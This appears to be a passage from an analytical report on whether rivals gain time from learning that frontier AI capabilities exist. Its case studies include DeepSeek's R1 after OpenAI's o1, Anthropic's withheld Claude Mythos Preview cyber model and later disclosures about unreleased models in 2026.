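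The final reinforcement learning run for R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 chips, and the final training of R1 took about 80. Including the computing for the example data, the total was 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. That excludes the failed experiments and the far more expensive base model. But a company that had a suitable base model and knew what to do could finish the training in 12 days.

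### Was DeepSeek already working on it?

DeepSeek had much of the method before o1 appeared. Its researchers published GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, in a paper on mathematical reasoning in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI's announcement. DeepSeek had already used the algorithm on mathematics and had a strong base model on the way, so it did not need OpenAI to suggest reinforcement learning.

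It is less clear when DeepSeek began to train models to write very long chains of thought, which is what made o1 and R1 different from earlier work. One passage in the R1 paper bears on the date but doesn't settle it. Guo and colleagues write that they conducted experiments on Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model released in August 2024, "prior to the launch of the first reasoning model". If they ran the experiments before o1's launch in September, DeepSeek had found the effect independently. But their stated purpose was to make sure the base model had never seen another model's reasoning, which required only that the base model be older than o1. The results also include scores on the 2025 AIME, so at least some of the testing took place months after the launch.

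DeepSeek's failed attempts make espionage look unlikely, because a team that had stolen OpenAI's method would hardly have spent time on tree search or on models that were too small. They also resemble the earlier example of a rival testing approaches one by one. If the small models failed before September, DeepSeek continued without outside proof that success was possible. If they failed afterwards, o1 was a good reason for DeepSeek to blame the size of the models rather than the idea, and to risk a much larger run.

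OpenAI's o1 appears to have influenced what DeepSeek did next, or at least how DeepSeek presented its work. The first line of DeepSeek's November release compared R1-Lite with o1-preview, and the release included a chart much like OpenAI's, showing AIME scores rising with the length of the reasoning. DeepSeek also used the AIME as its main test while developing R1. These similarities can point to copying, but the AIME is a famous exam that an independent team might well have picked too.

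Three Chinese developers released reasoning models within about two months of one another, all after o1. The announcement of o1 may have prompted these releases, or the developers may simply have become ready at the same time. DeepSeek found that reinforcement learning worked only on a sufficiently capable base model, and several companies were acquiring such models in 2024. Researchers with the same tools often reach the same result independently, as when unconnected wartime projects each had to solve Wiener's integral equation.

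There isn't enough evidence to choose one explanation for all three companies, since only DeepSeek has described its work in detail.

### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI's outputs?

OpenAI offered a different explanation soon after R1's release, saying it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms of use forbid. If DeepSeek had built R1 this way, access to those models would have mattered much more than the news about o1. In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer of distilling its Claude models on a large scale.

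The suspicion was reasonable, because distillation works very well, as DeepSeek showed with its own models. It trained one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's outputs and another by reinforcement learning alone. The first scored 72.6 per cent on the AIME and the second scored 47. Even a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, scored 28.9 per cent, about three times GPT-4o's score.

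But those models learned from complete chains of thought, and OpenAI did not show o1's to users. A company that copied o1's replies would have obtained only final answers and summaries, which could help it build a set of practice problems or improve a chatbot's style but leave out most of the reasoning that R1 had to produce. Hiding the chains probably protected o1 better than any other precaution OpenAI took. DeepSeek (2025) removed much of the benefit to the industry of hiding them by releasing R1's weights and explicitly allowing others to distil the model.

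DeepSeek concedes part of the charge. Guo and colleagues say that they trained the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model may therefore have learned from those models indirectly. They deny deliberately including such text in the last phase of its training. They also say that the base model's data ends in July 2024, two months before o1 came out. If so, the web pages could have contained GPT-4's answers but not o1's.

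DeepSeek says the reasoning examples for the later stages of training came from R1-Zero and an intermediate version of R1. Another 200,000 examples, on subjects such as writing and translation, came largely from the data for an earlier DeepSeek chatbot.

Limited access to o1 is not a convincing defence for DeepSeek. Its R1 paper takes o1's scores on the standard tests from OpenAI's publications because, it says, the model was difficult to access from mainland China. But the same paper reports how often o1 refused DeepSeek's own safety questions, so DeepSeek's researchers had access by the time they ran that test. They may have gained it only after R1's release, since the comparison includes a Claude model released in February 2025.

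The experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B is better evidence that a model can acquire this kind of reasoning without training on o1's outputs, because the base model was too old to have been trained on them. Reinforcement learning raised its AIME score to 22.3 per cent, compared with 7.9 for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version, though this is still far below R1's score. Other researchers have since taken up the approach. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) cites R1 and Kimi k1.5 alongside Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open-source project that applies reinforcement learning directly to a base model.

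None of this disproves the allegations. DeepSeek might have distilled OpenAI's models for some purposes and still have discovered its training method independently. Distillation of Claude would tell us little about R1, because Claude was a different company's model. Most likely, text from OpenAI's older models made DeepSeek's base model somewhat better, and reinforcement learning produced most of the remaining improvement. Reinforcement learning can only select from what a model can already write, so the improvement to the base model may have mattered more than its size suggests.

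### How much time o1 saved

DeepSeek could have begun the project after the announcement. It already had an algorithm, and the final runs took less than two weeks, so 130 days was enough time to start, fail several times and succeed.

But whenever the work began, DeepSeek could not finish R1 without its base model, V3, which it released on 26 December 2024, only 25 days before R1. R1 needed both a training method and a model strong enough to benefit from it, just as the Soviet bomb needed both a design and plutonium. If DeepSeek already intended to use reinforcement learning on V3, the news about o1 may have saved it a few weeks or nothing at all. If DeepSeek decided to try it because of o1, the news saved however long DeepSeek would otherwise have taken to make that decision, which could be many months.

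Zero is a reasonable lower limit, but the evidence does not support an upper one, so no range is defensible. A middle figure, such as the six months Cottier estimated for GPT-3, would be misleading because it would fit neither a company that had already started nor one that had not considered starting.

Later reasoning models are even less useful for measuring the effect, because from 20 January 2025 anyone could read DeepSeek's method and download the weights. Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version* quotes DeepSeek as "fully disclosing the training techniques". Only companies that had begun before then were working from OpenAI's hints. For DeepSeek, the most useful missing fact is when its small models failed. If that was before 12 September 2024, DeepSeek had kept going without OpenAI's encouragement, and there would be little case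 left for a large saving.

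## Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced but withheld

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which the company said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It did not plan to put the model on general sale and gave access only to selected organisations, for defensive work. Rivals therefore saw claims and test scores but could not query the model or train their own models on its answers, as DeepSeek could have done with OpenAI's public models. If merely knowing that a capability is possible speeds rivals up, the effect should be easier to see here than with o1.

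### The leak of 26 March

Outsiders first learned of the model by accident. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store. Its publishing system made uploaded files public by default. Two security researchers, Roy Paz and Alexandre Pauwels, had separately found the material, which included close to 3,000 unpublished files. After Fortune alerted Anthropic, the company closed the store, blamed "human error" and confirmed that it was testing its most capable model so far.

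In the leaked draft, Anthropic described a new tier of models, larger and more expensive to run than Opus, its biggest until then. It wrote that it had finished training the model and that it was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The size and running cost suggested that scale explained at least part of this lead, so rivals could learn a little about how to build such a model, as well as that one existed. But readers had only Anthropic's word for how capable the model was.

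In late March, Anthropic also accidentally published nearly 2,000 source files of Claude Code, its programming assistant, according to the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark, whose reaction is translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*. The files showed in detail how the software around the model worked, though not the model itself. A rival whose coding tools improved that summer may have learned from them, which makes it harder to attribute any later catching up to the news about Mythos.

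### What the announcement gave away

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and described three that the maintainers had already fixed, one of which had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

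For many of the unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Nobody can recover the document from the code, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had the finding in April. This is a clever way to claim a success without giving away the method. But nobody can use the hash as evidence of feasibility until the details are released, so a sceptic in April had to judge by the examples already public.

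Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), more than 240 pages long, was the first the company had published for a model it was not making generally available. Staff had been using an early version of the model since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. OpenAI waited much longer before publishing the GPT-3 paper.

The passage most useful to rivals discussed why the model had improved so much. On Anthropic's index of test results, its models had recently improved between 1.9 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the company divided the period. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not to help from earlier AI models. It gave outside reviewers more detail but told the public only that the advance was "research-sensitive". A rival thus learned that some undisclosed idea had worked, but not what it was or which stage of training it affected, which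 is about as much as Flerov had learned from the missing papers on fission.

Anthropic made the general route public, saying that the model's cyber skills came from its ability to write code and reason. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* pointed out that every other laboratory was already pursuing the same general improvements. Its author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic. The announcement would have confirmed other frontier developers' existing plans.

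### The British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, supplied the first detailed independent figures. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a 73 per cent success rate on expert-level tasks in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. AISI also ran a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

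AISI warned that its simulated networks had no active defenders and that its tests did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. It therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended organisation.

These results made the announcement more credible, because a government laboratory that runs its own tests has far fewer reasons to exaggerate than a company preparing to sell an expensive model.

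For about a month, however, the published scores were too low, because AISI had tested an early version of the model that was considerably weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that the newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. A rival that used the April scores as its target would have been trying to match a model that Anthropic had already surpassed.

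### Who was surprised?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one score and fitted a straight line to the scores of the best models since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

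Most of those benchmarks measure exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch found much weaker evidence of a jump in the separate skill of finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations were 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had just given away up to $100 million of computing for finding flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones on the same budget.

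Some specialists thought that earlier tools had been nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding flaws. The lead maintainer of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, saw no evidence that the model outdid the AI scanners his project had already used. In curl, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This was a single, difficult case, because other tools had already helped remove most of the detectable flaws. The security start-up AISLE reported that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. That is weaker evidence than it may seem, because recognising a flaw in code that somebody else has picked out is usually easier than finding it among millions of lines. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite security researchers but said it had found no new kinds of flaw.

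People who followed AI testing had reason to expect such a model soon. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. A research director who knew these figures might have thought such a model likely within a year but unlikely as early as April. As with GPT-3, Epoch's seven months measures only how early the model arrived, and a rival that expected the capability by Christmas would be unlikely to have abandoned its work in March.

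### Chinese readers

Anthropic does not officially offer its models in China, but Chinese programmers use them widely, and the Chinese technology press covered the announcement at length. ChinaTalk found that few of these writers loudly doubted Anthropic's claims. An anonymous security researcher told the consumer outlet X.PIN that if the claims were all true, half of his profession might as well jump into a river. He later said he had been exaggerating, but he still expected AI to let people with little skill carry out serious attacks. Security specialists may have learned more from the announcement than AI developers did.

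Several writers read the announcement as a commercial opportunity for Anthropic. Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, suggested that "collecting protection money makes money too". In its satirical version of the sales pitch, Anthropic's chief executive warns that evil nations are only six months to a year behind and then asks for payment. The technology commentator Cyber Zen Heart focused more on the price, $25 for a million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $125 for a million of output. In the commentator's reading, Anthropic had moved far enough ahead of its own earlier models to charge for a new tier.

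Founder Park also warned that if leading companies stop selling their best models, Chinese developers will no longer be able to distil them, and will find it increasingly difficult even to learn how those models solve problems. Analysts at the consulting firm IDC in China complained that Glasswing excluded Chinese companies, which would have to find and fix flaws by themselves in the same open-source software that Glasswing's partners were securing.

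Both complaints are about lost access, not about learning that such a model was possible. That fits the view that Chinese developers already believed it was, but the complaints came from journalists, commentators and consultants, none of whom decided how a Chinese AI company spent its money. A manager whose budget had doubled because of Mythos would have had little reason to announce it.

### GPT-5.5, sixteen days later

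OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement and 28 days after the leak. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* put GPT-5.5's success rate on AISI's expert tasks at 71.4 per cent, against 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as many as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested.

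Four weeks is too short to conceive, train and test a new flagship model. A company with a finished base model might just fit in a short final round of training, as DeepSeek did with R1, but OpenAI was already working on the problem. In February it had released GPT-5.3-Codex, which Nolan describes as the first model it had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities. The two companies had clearly been working in parallel, though an observer who had only AISI's test dates might have concluded that OpenAI had copied Anthropic in a fortnight.

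The news may still have influenced how OpenAI presented GPT-5.5 or which day it released the model. Such a confirmation effect would have changed the publicity without improving the model.

GPT-5.5 also limits how much time the Mythos announcement could have saved anyone else. Any rival that needed proof that a model could finish AISI's network attack would have had it by the end of April anyway, so Anthropic's announcement brought that proof forward by a few weeks at most. By Epoch's central figures, the stronger April version of Mythos was roughly three and a half months of ordinary progress ahead of GPT-5.5, and the trend line would have reached its level in early November 2026. So even the capability that only Anthropic could demonstrate would probably have become public within about seven months.

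### How soon did open-weight models catch up?

A developer that started work because of Mythos could have finished by the second half of 2026. Judging whether the news made a difference requires knowing how far behind such developers normally are. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, matched the best open-weight models with the older closed models that performed most like them. GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as good on short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then four months old. In the simulated network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, then seven months old. In AISI's tests of models from January to September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

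The usual gap depends on what the tests cover. AISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4-Pro, from April 2026, was about five months behind on short cyber tasks. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that the same model was about eight months behind on a broader set of abilities.

If followers can reproduce a sudden jump as quickly as they reproduce ordinary progress, a gap of four to seven months implies that one of them would match Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026. But if they keep to their old pace, they also have to make up the seven months by which Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend, so a match should come between March and June 2027. A match before August 2026 would suggest that something had sped them up, though the cause could be copying rather than the announcement.

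The first claim that another model had matched Mythos came in June, when ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that security researchers considered GLM-5.2 equal to Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios. AISI's results for GLM-5.2 make it very unlikely that the model matched Mythos in cyber skills overall.

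Moonshot's Kimi K3 came closer. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts. Moonshot had released it on 16 July, 100 days after the Mythos announcement.

| Model | Developer | Available from | Average steps completed, of 32 | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | 16 | 0 |
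| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Anthropic | not released | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | Anthropic | April 2026, partners only | not stated | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April 2026 | not stated | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | June 2026 | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |

The single success makes Kimi K3 look closer to Mythos Preview than it was. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, almost the same as Opus 4.6, which was released five months earlier. A five-month gap is ordinary. Ten attempts are also too few to distinguish one success from three. On a test of exploit development with 41 real flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, full control over what the target program does, while the leading models achieved it for 20 of the flaws on average.

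Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, is the best candidate for a real match to Mythos. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reported that in Anthropic's tests, published in September, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts and Mythos in 14 per cent. It is unclear which version of Mythos was tested. Anthropic had a commercial reason not to overstate the abilities of a much cheaper rival, but it also argues for restricting strong models, and a capable Chinese model that anyone can download helps that argument.

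Other testers found a wider gap. GLM-5.3 completed three of the thirteen attack scenarios set by the security company Irregular at least once. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had by then placed in its highest category of cyber risk, completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. CAISI's parent body, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems. Four months before August is April, when both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared, so this estimate is at least compatible with a match.

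GLM-5.3 therefore came close to Mythos Preview on one published test, four to five months after the announcement. That is at the fast end of the normal range, and no later model had clearly matched Mythos Preview across several kinds of test. If followers had kept to their old trend, even this partial match should have taken until 2027. Something helped Z.ai reproduce much of the jump, but Anthropic's announcement is only one of several possible explanations. GPT-5.5 had been on sale since April, so Z.ai could have copied its outputs. The gap had also begun to narrow before the announcement, since DeepSeek must have trained V4-Pro by then. And the general progress in coding that produced Mythos was under way everywhere.

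I can find no sign in these dates that the news itself saved Z.ai time, though they would not show a saving of a few weeks.

### Stamos's six months

On the day of the announcement, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that open-weight models would catch up at finding bugs in "something like six months". That would be about 7 October. After that, he said, every ransomware gang would be able to find bugs and turn them into attacks cheaply, without leaving traces for the police.

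He was roughly right about bug finding, and possibly too cautious. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a comparison that it dates to 23 November. The Israeli company A Security planted 14 flaws in each of several specially built web applications. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of them in every run, more than any model from Google, xAI or OpenAI. GLM-5.3 averaged 86 per cent and was the only model to find every flaw at least once in three runs. A Security did not test an Anthropic model, and it ran the models it did test inside its own product, so the ranking might change in a different set-up.

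The forecast was also fairly easy to fulfil. If Epoch is right that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, open-weight developers had little catching up to do. The second half of the prediction was bolder. GLM-5.3's score of 12 per cent suggests that open-weight models were becoming able to build attacks as well, but a laboratory score does not show that criminals in general could do it.

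### The case for announcing

Anthropic justified going public by arguing that similar models would soon spread and that defenders needed to start work before that happened. Software maintainers cannot prepare for a threat they have not heard of. AISI similarly regards the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for people with access to the closed ones to prepare.

Much of this preparation did not require a public announcement. Anthropic reported flaws privately to the people who could fix them, and several partners had been using the model for weeks before 7 April. According to Platformer, the company had also briefed senior American officials. The surge in recorded vulnerabilities is therefore good evidence for sharing the model with defenders, but it does little to justify announcing the model publicly.

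Publicity mattered most to the many organisations that Glasswing left out. A hospital or a small software company would never have received a private briefing, but it could respond to a public warning by installing updates sooner. AISI used its April results to urge organisations to do this, and later wrote that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had prompted international warnings. Nobody has measured how many organisations acted on them. IDC's Chinese clients could benefit too, since repairs to open-source programs such as Linux are available to users everywhere.

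Platformer noted that the announcement gave thieves a much stronger incentive to steal the model's weights. It was also an attention hazard, because criminals who had never thought of using AI to hunt for flaws could learn from it that the method worked. But secrecy would have gained very little time. The leak had already revealed the model's existence, more than 50 organisations were about to use it, and OpenAI was 16 days from releasing something similar.

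Anthropic could have warned defenders that attacks were about to become easier and faster without revealing that the model was larger than Opus or that an undisclosed research advance had improved it. Maintainers did not need those two details, which were the ones most likely to interest other developers. The price was harder to hide, because partners would eventually have to pay it.

The value of the head start depends on how many flaws remain. Stamos described two possibilities to Platformer. In the hopeful one, the number of flaws is huge but finite, so each repair permanently leaves attackers with fewer to exploit. In the other, every new model reveals kinds of flaw that nobody had imagined, and defenders have to start again. Mozilla reported that Mythos Preview found no new kinds of flaw, which supports the hopeful possibility, at least for that model. On 6 October, almost six months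 after the announcement, Anthropic opened applications for a wider programme that gives qualifying security professionals access to its most capable models, including a successor, Mythos 5.1. By then GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had been out for at least five weeks.

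## Disclosures about unreleased models in the second half of 2026

After Mythos Preview, OpenAI and Anthropic continued to publish facts about models that outsiders could not yet use. They released a risk rating, mathematical proofs, figures on how much research their models were doing, and measurements from training. Employees also gave unofficial accounts. A rival could learn very different things from each kind of disclosure.

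### A risk rating for GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in the company's safety rules. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI said the model had reached that level. Selected customers began to get access two days later.

A rating like this shows only whether a model is above a threshold. Rivals learned that Astra was above it, but not how far above or how OpenAI had trained it. The August wording revealed even less. A developer may be unable to rule out a dangerous level of capability because the model is very strong, or because the tests have become too easy to show how strong it is.

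Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival gave Astra a 0.3 chance of reaching the level. It thinks OpenAI would issue such a warning 95 per cent of the time if Astra was going to reach it, and 40 per cent of the time if not. After the warning, the rival's estimate should be

0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.50.

The September statement would then raise the probability almost to 1. Reuters reported that in August OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its tightened controls. This makes the warning more believable, because a company that only wanted publicity would be less likely to delay its own work.

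In February OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High", one level below Critical, so a rival could see from the two ratings that the company had moved up a level in about seven months. The starting date is uncertain because OpenAI had applied the February rating as a precaution.

Few serious rivals were probably as doubtful as the one in the example, since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both completed AISI's simulated network attack in the spring. The August warning also came only 27 days before customers began using Astra, which limits how much time it could have saved anyone. The warning was probably more useful to governments and to companies that had to defend their networks than to rivals.

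### OpenAI's mathematics papers

In September OpenAI credited an internal model with solving a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 6 October it released hundreds of the model's mathematical results, intended for mathematicians. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes how the company consulted an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and set up procedures for revising and citing the papers.

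The Next Web counted 722 manuscripts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), an outside audit published four days after the release, counted 372 problems. OpenAI claimed to have solved 63 per cent of them completely and to have settled special cases of another 27 per cent. It supplied complete proofs for 42 per cent in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. At the time of the audit, nobody had confirmed that the problems as stated in Lean matched the originals. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which the auditors considered normal for research mathematics.

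Rivals could learn more from the audit's other figures. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems and claimed results on roughly 9 per cent of them. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI spent between $1,100 and $11,000 per result, or at most about $4 million altogether. A research director could present the cost per result to a board as something close to a rate of return.

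Rivals could also learn a little about the method from the cost. Leech and colleagues concluded from it that the model could not have worked as a swarm of 10,000 agents, as OpenAI's earlier system had. A rival that had thought it needed such a swarm could now try something much cheaper. But OpenAI disclosed very little about its method, publishing its prompts and short summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the problems.

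### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website saying that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof only as 17 million lines of Lean code. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reported that a machine-written draft in ordinary prose was more than 250,000 pages long.

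Volunteers checked the code within a day. They first had to make sure that it proved the real hypothesis and not a statement that only resembled it, as the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains. They used two independent tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with a version experts had already vetted, then ran the proof through several checking programs written in different languages. Two of these programs come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false argument.

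Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that separate checks at the University of Waterloo also found no errors. On 25 November an Anthropic team working with Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length, which also passed. But mathematicians still lacked a complete proof they could read. Rubinstein's guide, a 265-page draft, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it does not prove outright.

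Rivals therefore had almost no reason to doubt the theorem, whereas readers of the leaked Mythos announcement had only Anthropic's word. The checks could not show how much of the work Claude had done. Alpöge wrote that he had steered the research, and he credited Claude with the crucial steps. He adapted a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, replacing a technique that fails for whole numbers with a chain of transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

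It is also uncertain which model Alpöge used. He mentioned only Claude, according to the AFP report in Știrile ProTV's *Ipoteza Riemann, rezolvată*. Mills (2026) reported in Axios's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that it was an unreleased "research" version. If Mills is right, rivals had only the proof and could not distil the model.

The proof could still be useful as training data. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* estimates that the proof's 17 million lines probably exceed all the Lean code people have ever written. A rival that trained on them would learn from the finished steps but not the failed attempts that led to them, much like a company that copied o1's answers without its chains of thought.

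### Surprise, and a possible confirmation effect

Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. They had some warning. In August, Anthropic had said that an unreleased Claude had improved an old result related to the hypothesis, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that AI had proved a weaker statement and that human experts had already worked through the proof.

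Alpöge described something like a confirmation effect. In his note he praised OpenAI's taste in mathematics and wrote that its earlier work had shown him that Navier–Stokes "was going to fall". He and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, posted results on related equations in September, on the same day OpenAI announced its solution. On 20 November they announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's.

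This remark is valuable because researchers seldom admit that a competitor's success raised their expectations. However, the pair may have learned more than the fact that OpenAI had succeeded. Buckmaster had heard about OpenAI's project and saw similarities to his own work, and he and an OpenAI researcher publicly disputed what had happened between them over credit. Alpöge was working on fluids in a personal capacity, so his remark also doesn't show whether Anthropic changed its spending.

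The date of an announcement can be a misleading guide to when the work began. On 20 November, hours after Alpöge's note appeared, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing a different proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI. The manuscript was 940 pages long and far from ready. Masullo had shared his work with other mathematicians months earlier, so Alpöge's news could only have affected when the public heard about it.

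### Is a proof evidence of danger?

Yudkowsky compared the Riemann proof to a company announcing "a million tons of 15% enriched uranium", which is not yet weapons-grade but could become so through the same process. He argued that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. Understanding AI also considers the possibility that this kind of intelligence does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

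Yudkowsky's argument works best for tasks that a computer can check. A program can check whether a proof is valid or whether an attack gained control of a test machine. A rival that already trains models on checkable answers, as DeepSeek did with R1, has good reason to think it can go further. A proof is much weaker evidence about biological weapons or political manipulation, where a developer can't score thousands of attempts automatically. Even for cyberattacks, a direct test is better evidence than a proof, and OpenAI's Critical rating concerned the harmful ability itself.

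No government has publicly attributed a security decision to either set of mathematical results.

### How much research the models do

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

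On 6 September, in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. Both companies were addressing a public debate about how fast AI was developing, but their competitors could also read the figures.

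A competitor could not calculate a rate of return from Anthropic's 26 per cent figure. If the figure measured working time, Claude's share took no time, and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The actual gain could be larger because Claude also helps with work it does not lead, or smaller if it leads mostly short tasks.

The figures revealed no method, and the only direction they suggested was the most obvious one, giving research tasks to the model. They did give reason for confidence that models could do research. A manager who doubted this would have found the rise since February hard to ignore, although a company with its own strong coding model could have tested this itself.

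### OpenAI's training figures

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay unusually addressed to competitors. He wanted them to agree on limits to AI development, and as a first step he published measurements from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Companies normally treat such data as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

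Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token. If the model gives probability p to each token that actually comes next, then

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of log p over all N tokens.

Lower scores are better. OpenAI measured the scores on its internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. The table's last column converts each score into the typical probability the model gave to the correct token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

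| Model | Log-perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | fluent conversation | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | useful chains of thought | 40% |
| Model used for the mathematics | 0.76 | groundbreaking proofs | 47% |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | unknown | about 50% |

A competitor could not learn from these scores how to build a better model, because OpenAI did not disclose the designs, the training data or the amount of computing used. The competitor could see how much each model had improved, but without the computing figures it could not calculate the improvement per unit of computing.

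It could, however, get some direction from the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same score, although almost three years separate them. He infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining, mainly from reasoning models. Scores began to improve again, steeply, with GPT-5.3. Pachocki attributed the change mostly to long-term investment in research and computing. A company deciding whether to spend its next billion on pretraining or on reinforcement learning would find that useful, and I think it was the most valuable thing OpenAI revealed in the essay.

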